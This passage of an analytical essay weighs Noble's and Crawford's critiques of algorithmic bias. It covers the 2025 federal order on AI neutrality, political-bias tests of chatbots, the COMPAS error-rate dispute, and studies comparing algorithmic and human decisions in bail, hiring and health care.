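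The mistake came from applying one rule to every picture. Showing a mixture of people is a defensible response to "a doctor", where the baseline is open to choice, but the baseline for a German soldier in 1943 is a matter of historical fact. The episode also made it harder to believe that image programs simply reflect the world, since Google had plainly decided who should appear.

### The federal order on neutrality

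On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites the Gemini pictures, without naming Google, as an example of a model that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order requires large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when a user asks for facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

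The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies, issued guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Under the guidance, contracts must require compliance, and a vendor that fails to comply can lose the contract. The order also lets the government charge that vendor for shutting the system down. Vendors comply mostly by supplying documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and by giving users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the guidance sets no minimum score.

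The think tank Brookings tested seven chatbots that the public uses and found that all but Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. Chatbots used inside government may differ more, because an agency can give them its own instructions, but the public cannot test those versions.

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked the models behind the main chatbots more than two dozen political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57 percent and only left-leaning arguments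 in 43 percent, according to The Decoder.

Chatbots with a conservative image also leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still took only the left's side more often than only the right's. Arya, from the right-wing site Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, though Gab says it built the model on conservative principles. This suggests that a model's political leaning depends heavily on the text it was trained on and is not easy to change by instruction.

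Anthropic replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because Claude usually has more room to give context. That is a fair point about 30-word answers, but Gemini fit both sides into the same space. OpenAI and Google both said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post had asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure bias

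*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's own test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A typical pair consists of a request to argue for the Democrats' approach to an issue and a request to argue for the Republicans' approach. A second AI model compares the answers and judges whether they are equally thorough and helpful. It also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the other side. On even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97, xAI's Grok 4 got 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89 and Meta's Llama 4 got 66. Anthropic released the test so that others could run it.

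OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. A model grades the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, or echoing the user's anger. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral questions and more in answers to emotional ones, especially emotional questions with a left-wing slant. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's ordinary answers showed any political bias.

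That figure is far below the Post's 80 percent partly because most messages to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one message in 1,000 raised a political dispute, and a tenth of the answers to those messages were biased, the rate over all messages would be 0.01 percent. OpenAI also defines bias more narrowly than the Post, which counted any answer as biased if it gave arguments from only one side.

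MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, rejected OpenAI's finding that bias appears mainly in answers to emotional questions. It said chatbots had also given biased answers to neutral questions, such as which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. But the group asked for a one-word answer, so any chatbot that followed the instruction had to take a side, however calmly the question was worded.

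Anthropic's scores and the Post's differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's test checks whether a model serves both sides equally, while the Post's checks the content of its answers. A model could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans on request and still take one side when a user asks a plain question. It would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. As with measures of fairness, a company that reports a single score has chosen which property to measure.

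### Whether neutrality can be a requirement

The order and the two books both say that AI systems can reflect someone's politics while appearing impartial, but they differ on where the politics comes from. The order treats neutrality as a model's normal condition, which a developer can spoil by adding an ideology. Noble and Crawford think that no system is neutral by default, and that calling one neutral only hides the choices behind it.

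The order's text gives them some support. Its only example of dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among that ideology's concepts. Both ideas are open to dispute, but so are their denials, and the order lists no dogma from the right. A federal chatbot that endorsed the argument of *Algorithms of Oppression* would be more likely to break the rule than one that rejected it.

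The word "intentionally" limits the rule further, to bias that developers mean to introduce. A developer whose model leans left only because of the text it learned from has not broken the rule, nor has one whose model is unintentionally biased against people who speak African American English. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of people in rich, educated Western countries. The order barely addresses this kind of slant, which is what Noble and Crawford mostly write about.

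Some answers are more slanted than others, even though none can be perfectly neutral. By the Post's standard, Gemini was clearly more balanced than ChatGPT. Ordinary users can tell the difference too. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had a representative sample of 10,000 Americans judge answers from earlier models, and people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. A government can reasonably ask for this balance in software it buys with everyone's taxes, provided it says how it will measure balance.

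Scholars who call neutrality impossible reply, with good reason, that a middle position also has effects and often helps whoever is already stronger. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against, while none of the other models argued for conquest. If a rule requires chatbots to give both sides, somebody must still decide which questions have two sides worth giving, and the order's guidance does not settle who should.

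## Objections to the general argument, and replies

Reviewers and prize committees mostly admired both books. Noble won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2021, a large grant that the winner can spend on anything. The Society for the History of Technology gave *Atlas of AI* its Sally Hacker Prize for 2022 and called the book "a sober corrective to wild fables about AI". A reviewer in *Leonardo*, a journal of art and technology, wanted media literacy courses to include Noble's book, and Resseguier (2021), in *Thinking AI with a hammer*, called Crawford's "a great contribution to the field". Crawford's website quotes similar praise from *Science*, and De Gruyter Brill quotes a reviewer in a journal of press and politics who hoped Noble's book would change policy, though authors and publishers choose the most favorable sentences to quote.

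Some of the praise is inaccurate. The MacArthur Foundation's profile announcing Noble's award, *Safiya Noble*, credits her with explaining that Google based its ranking methods on the Library of Congress classification. Google's founders actually took the idea for PageRank from academic citation.

### What the critics found

The best-known attack on Noble's book came from a historian who had not read it. Ryan Burns, a geographer who had read it and shares her politics, made better objections. Burns (2019), in *Book Review Symposium*, complains that Noble never shows an algorithm, only its results. A search company may run several versions of its software at once and link many programs together, so a screenshot can't reveal which part went wrong. He adds that results also depend on what Google knows about the person searching. (Her students had partly dealt with this by signing out of their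 accounts.)

In *Author's reply*, Noble (2019) conceded that she might not have explained her method clearly, and mentioned that she had cut the detailed methods chapters when she turned her dissertation into a book. But she defended close reading, arguing that a scholar can interpret a Beyoncé video without explaining how the film equipment works. Her argument holds for what a results page means to a girl who sees it. It is less convincing about causes, because anyone who blames the camera for a distorted picture needs to know something about cameras. A regulator who ordered Google to fix the page would likewise need to know something about how the search engine works.

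Noble also recalled that when she first presented her work at a major conference, in 2010, a senior scholar told her angrily, "Maybe Black women just do more porn, because the algorithm can't be racist." This is only one remark, but it shows that an academic could hold the belief Noble attributes to the public and use it to dismiss her evidence.

Thatcher (2019), in *Book Review Symposium*, noted that Noble mentions only in passing the Black workers who mine minerals and dismantle discarded electronics. He wanted geographers to connect this exploitation with how Black people appear in search results. Crawford's book discussed the mining two years later.

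Crawford's reviewers had fewer complaints about method, although Lyons found many errors in her account of his photographs. David Zvi Kalman, in AI and Faith's *Review of Kate Crawford’s Atlas of AI*, thought her criticisms were similar to those in popular magazines, and that her achievement was combining them into one story. Jansen and Pooley, in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, admire the book but point out that it does not consider medicine. This is a serious gap because Crawford visits mines, warehouses and archives of police photographs, where readers meet few people whom AI has helped.

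Crawford's best-known line, quoted in Evangelical Focus' *‘Atlas of AI’ by Kate Crawford* (2023), is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The claim that AI isn't intelligent has held up less well than the claim that it isn't artificial. She argues that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training or rules set in advance, but much the same is true of a radiologist. AI programs now do much work that anyone would call intelligent if a person did it. Little in her argument about power depends on the slogan, and a highly intelligent system could serve its owners even better than a stupid one.

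### Whether only the use of a technology can be biased

Many people think of technology as a neutral tool, like a knife, which can peel an apple or kill someone but is not to blame for either. Wharton Magazine's *A Critical Examination of Artificial Intelligence* starts from a similar idea, comparing AI to a car that carries people or a generator that converts energy. If this view is right, Noble and Crawford should blame the people who use computer systems, not the systems.

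In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Pitt argued that values belong to people, who act on them, and that objects don't contain any. Many people with different aims help to make a complicated object, so he thought it unclear whose values it would contain. He also argued that no one can point to a value in an object. The plans of a bridge, for example, show its height but no values.

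Pitt chose a bridge because of a story that Winner made famous in 1980. In the story, Robert Moses, the official who built the parkways on Long Island, New York, made the overpasses low, some with only nine feet of clearance, to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses. This made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, to reach Jones Beach, a park Moses had created. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

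Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, showed in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the story was badly flawed. The rules already banned buses and trucks from the parkways, so Moses didn't need low bridges to stop them. Low bridges were normal on such roads, and there were other ways to reach the beach. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and found that they averaged about nine feet on one of Moses's parkways, compared with a little over ten on similar roads north of the city. This suggests Moses may have wanted them low, but by Winner's figure for the height of a bus, the bridges on the other roads would have been too low for buses as well.

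Joerges's correction undermines the example but doesn't prove Pitt right. Officials can repeal a ban on buses quickly, but the bridges would remain. The philosopher Boaz Miller similarly argues in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that values in objects matter because objects outlast their builders' intentions. It is enough to show that the bridge makes a journey easier for some people than for others, without finding a value in the concrete itself. Anyone can check whether a bus fits under the bridge by measuring both.

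Gabbrielle Johnson applied a related argument to software in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023). A program that sorts cases into yes and no can make two kinds of mistake, and its maker has to decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other, as when setting the threshold of a face recognition program. The data can't settle this choice, because the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Pitt could answer that the threshold is only a number and the judgment belongs to the person who set it, but he would then disagree with Johnson about little except the wording.

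The neutral-tool view fails if a well-meaning user gets unequal results from a tool because of how someone else made it. Suppose a fair security guard uses a program that falsely matches Kenyan women far more often than Polish men. The guard will stop more innocent Kenyan women than Polish men even while treating every alert alike, so the inequality can't come only from how the tool is used. But some effects do depend on the user. The same kind of face search that led police to arrest innocent people also cleared Andrew Conlyn, so it is hard to accept Crawford's sweeping statement that AI systems are "designed to discriminate".

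### Whether human judgment is worse

A biased program may still be fairer than the person it replaces. Noble and Crawford seldom make this comparison, though the case for using a program often depends on it.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, makes the comparison for bail. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or to jail until trial. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. Kleinberg's team trained a program on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013, using the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race.

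Nobody knows whether a person in jail would have come back to court. The team got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that chance largely decides who gets which judge. Lenient judges released many people, so the records show what those people did. The program could pick the riskiest of them to jail until it had jailed as many people as a strict judge would. The team then compared how often those still free missed court dates with how often people released by strict judges did.

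The team estimated that the program could have cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. It could have done this while also reducing the share of jailed defendants who were Black or Hispanic. The judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

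That was a simulation, in which the program's choices took effect. Real courts give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. The scores changed who got longer sentences, but there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. This was not necessarily a mistake, since many people think the young deserve less punishment. A program that predicts only crime can't take that into account.

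Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who overrode a program's bail recommendations. About 90 percent of them did worse than the program, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the program on both accuracy and fairness. So a court would do best to let only some judges override the program, but such a rule would be awkward to write into law.

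The newer evidence on hiring is also mixed. In a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), either human recruiters or an AI voice program interviewed some 70,000 job applicants, and people made the final choice. Applicants whom the AI interviewed got 12 percent more job offers, and fewer of them complained of sex discrimination. But in an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose among job candidates with and without advice from an AI. Without it, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates, but when the AI favored one race, they followed its advice up to 90 percent of the time.

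A program is sometimes easier to correct than a person. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost and treated high cost as a sign of great need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a better measure, which did not require changing the attitudes of thousands of doctors. But they could find the fault only because they had the program's scores and the patients' records. Outsiders rarely get these, so Crawford's concern with ownership is justified here.

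A program can also do harm because many institutions use the same one, as Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). Suppose ten employers each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, all ten will reject her about 6 times in a million. If they all use the same program, and it makes the same mistake every time, she has a 30 percent chance of being rejected by all ten, even though no single employer has become less fair.

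This doesn't refute the encoding claim, since a program can beat the average judge and still be biased, but it weakens the maintenance claim wherever the program replaces something worse. To show that a bail program keeps a social ranking in place, a critic has to compare it with New York's actual judges, not an ideal one.

### Biased by what standard

If no system is neutral, there is no unbiased system to compare others with, so it is unclear what "biased" means. The dispute over COMPAS, a program American courts used to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime, shows that this difficulty is real but manageable. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5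 percent of the white defendants.

The maker, Northpointe, answered that its scores meant the same thing for both races. Among those rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, and both sides' figures were correct.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a score sorts the people in two groups of 100 each. In the first group, 50 people go on to reoffend, and in the second, 20 do.

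| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Other people the score flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. But among people who do not reoffend, members of the first group are four times as likely to be flagged, so the score is not neutral in whom it wrongly flags.

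Nobody could remove the difference by writing better software of the same accuracy. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders the score catches, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is

p/(1 − p) × c × (1 − v)/v

For the first group this is 1 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.6, or 40 percent, and for the second it is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.6, or 10 percent. If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the results must differ too, unless the score produces no false alarms or identifies nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result the year before.

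A court could require the score to wrongly flag the same share of people, 10 percent, in each group. If the score still flagged 30 reoffenders in the first group, it could flag only 5 other people there, so 30 of the 35 people flagged, or 86 percent, would reoffend. Flagged members of the first group would then be much more likely to reoffend than flagged members of the second, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too hard on the second group.

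The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) doubts that unequal error rates show unfairness. In his thought experiment, people in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor bases its forecasts on those numbers. If one room has more coins that favor heads, the predictor's error rates will differ between the rooms, even though it treats everyone fairly. This is a good argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of bias.

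But a real defendant's score may be wrong. COMPAS was tested against new arrests, and an arrest depends on the police as well as the offender. Suppose that in both neighborhoods, Hill and River, 30 of every 100 former prisoners commit another crime, and the police catch 25 of those 30 in heavily patrolled River but only 10 in Hill. A score that predicts arrests perfectly will rate former prisoners from River as far more dangerous, though the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The encoding claim covers this case, but Hedden's argument doesn't, because it assumes that the number on each coin is correct.

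The objection therefore works against sweeping statements that everything is biased, but has little force against critics who specify how they measure bias, as ProPublica did. Noble usually compares one group's results with another's without saying how large a gap would count as bias. Crawford's position is less clear. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter on classification. Some imply that people can fix biased categories, such as the argument that better categories would solve the problem. Others imply that nobody can, such as the argument that all classification is an exercise of power. Brown thinks Crawford favors the argument from power but finds her undecided, and notes that she sometimes asks who gets to choose the categories. That question has an answer only if some choices are better than others.

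### Whether "power" explains too much

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, distrusted theories that could explain any event. He gave the example of a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both by a feeling of inferiority, so neither man's actions could prove them wrong.

The argument about power can work the same way. Emotion software harms the people it judges if it misreads their faces, and helps employers control them if it becomes accurate. Leif Weatherby makes the second argument in his review of *Atlas of AI* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, where he says that better accuracy would not change the purposes the software serves. He may well be right, but then the software's accuracy was never evidence for the claim about power. Crawford says that AI systems are "expressions of power", a description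 that could fit nearly anything that costs money to build.

Noble's argument is easier to test. Researchers could list several hundred names for social groups in advance, search for them in several places over several months, and have people rate the results without knowing which group's name had been searched. If degrading results were no more common for Black, Latina and Asian women than for white men, the encoding claim would fail for that search engine. If women and girls who saw degrading pages thought no worse of themselves, and other people thought no worse of them, the maintenance claim would be much weaker. Draws and colleagues found that the order of results did not change opinions, which is some evidence against her argument. The keyword tool that linked Black girls with pornography in 2020 supports it, because the same failure appeared years later in another product.

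Crawford's separate claims can also be proved wrong. A program that reliably matched what people said they felt would count against her chapter on emotions. A researcher could test her general claim by taking a random sample of the AI systems that large employers and government agencies bought in one year. For each system, the researcher would record who chose its purpose and whether the gap between the people it ranked or managed and those above them narrowed, compared with the gap for similar people elsewhere who had no such system. If most of the systems narrowed the gap, Crawford would be wrong that AI systems maintain social hierarchy.

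There is already some evidence that AI narrowed the gap between workers in one workplace. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer service agents at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best hardly gained. Crawford could reply that the company decided to install the assistant and kept much of the profit. But that reply is about the hierarchy between owners and workers, and the study measured differences among workers. She would have to say beforehand which of these hierarchies AI is supposed to preserve.

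The evidence is also mixed for Crawford's claim that the owners of capital decide what AI is for. Anyone with suitable computers can now download a capable AI model and use it for purposes its maker never chose, which counts against the claim. But large companies trained nearly all of these models, which supports it.

A broad idea can be useful without being testable as a whole. Crawford's idea that AI expresses power led her to ask about mines, data workers and electricity before most writers on AI did, and each of those questions had an answer that someone could measure. But the answers have to come from measurement, because the idea alone doesn't show how much of a data center's electricity goes to AI or whether a particular wage is unfair.

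### Regulation, public search and refusal

Noble wants governments to regulate Google and break it up. In a passage that Thatcher quotes, she also calls for "increased nonprofit and public research funding to explore alternatives to commercial information platforms". She wants people who design technology to learn the history of marginalized groups, too. Eden, in *Book Review*, agrees that Google is too big, but asks who should decide what a search engine brings up. He would like something closer to a librarian, and complains that Noble doesn't explain how this would work or what dangers it would bring.

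He is a little unfair about the first part. Noble imagines a results page that marks pornography in red, business in green and entertainment in orange, so that users can go straight to the kind of page they want. This would help a girl searching for words that describe her more than a plain list of ten links does. But somebody would have to decide which pages count as pornography, and sex education, art and health sites for gay teenagers would be in dispute at once. The people running a public search engine would have the same arguments about classification as the Library of Congress, over billions of pages.

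Eden is right about the dangers. A government that can make a search engine demote racist pages can also make it demote pages by the government's critics. In 2011 eight New Yorkers who supported democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for leaving their writings out of its American results. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, holding that the US Constitution protects a search engine's choices about what to show, as it protects a newspaper editor's. The ruling protected censorship by a company, but the opposite ruling would have let American officials and courts overrule editors.

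Google had won a similar case in 2003, brought by an Oklahoma company called Search King after its PageRank score dropped. The court ruled that the scores were opinions, which the Constitution protects. A year later, Google told people upset about Jew Watch that its ranking was objective. A ranking can follow strict rules and still express an opinion about which pages matter, but the public heard mainly about the rules. Google's own conduct is therefore useful evidence for the appearance claim.

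Breaking up Google and regulating what it shows are separate remedies, and the first carries less risk to speech because a government can force a company to compete without telling it how to rank pages. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with rivals. The order falls well short of what Noble wanted. It could help a new search engine start, but it would not make a rival treat Black girls any better if most of its users clicked on the same links.

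Public search has made a modest start in Europe, where a group of universities and computing centers has been building an open index of the web with European Union money. Outsiders began using the index in 2025. Anyone may build a search engine on it, so no single official has to choose the ranking. This answers part of Eden's worry, and it is closer to what Noble asked for than a state-run Google would be. After the 2016 election, Noble admitted in a postscript to her book that a publicly funded alternative might no longer seem possible in the United States. The federal order on "woke AI" suggests another reason for caution, since a government that pays for search may also want to define neutrality. In her 2019 reply, Noble still hoped for public projects free of investors' demands.

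Crawford's remedy is refusal, and she rejects the idea that tools which serve armies, police and capital are also fit to transform schools and hospitals. HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a review of her last chapter, criticizes her for calling for resistance "without much of a program, a strategy, or a point". Its writer, a doctoral student who teaches social work, also objects that she dismisses the possibility of turning AI to better uses, and mentions groups trying to build publicly governed systems. Weatherby, who is gloomier, thinks calls to keep AI out of certain areas are like "latching the barn door while plugging our ears to the stampede outside".

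These critics underrate refusal when it has a specific target. The European ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions is a refusal with a plan of action, a definition of what is forbidden and a fine for violations. Google employees refused to work on Project Maven, and the company withdrew. As a general policy, though, refusal has a drawback that Crawford doesn't consider. A hospital that rejected Obermeyer's corrected program would have to choose patients in some other way, perhaps through the same doctors and spending habits that had given Black patients too little care.

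Jansen and Pooley compare Crawford with Frank Pasquale, a law professor whose *New Laws of Robotics* came out at about the same time. Pasquale wants laws requiring AI to assist professionals instead of replacing them, and requiring every system to identify its creator and owner. Jansen and Pooley call Crawford the more radical of the two, but they think the difference comes mostly from the books' scope and intended readers.

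Crawford's later writing bears them out, since it argues for reform. In a 2021 article for *Nature*, she called for national regulation of emotion recognition. In a 2024 article for the same journal, she supported an American bill to set standards for measuring AI's environmental impact, but worried that reporting would be voluntary. Noble's language has meanwhile moved closer to that of *Atlas of AI*. In a statement published with her MacArthur Foundation award, she asked how people would undo "autonomous AI systems that threaten life on the planet".
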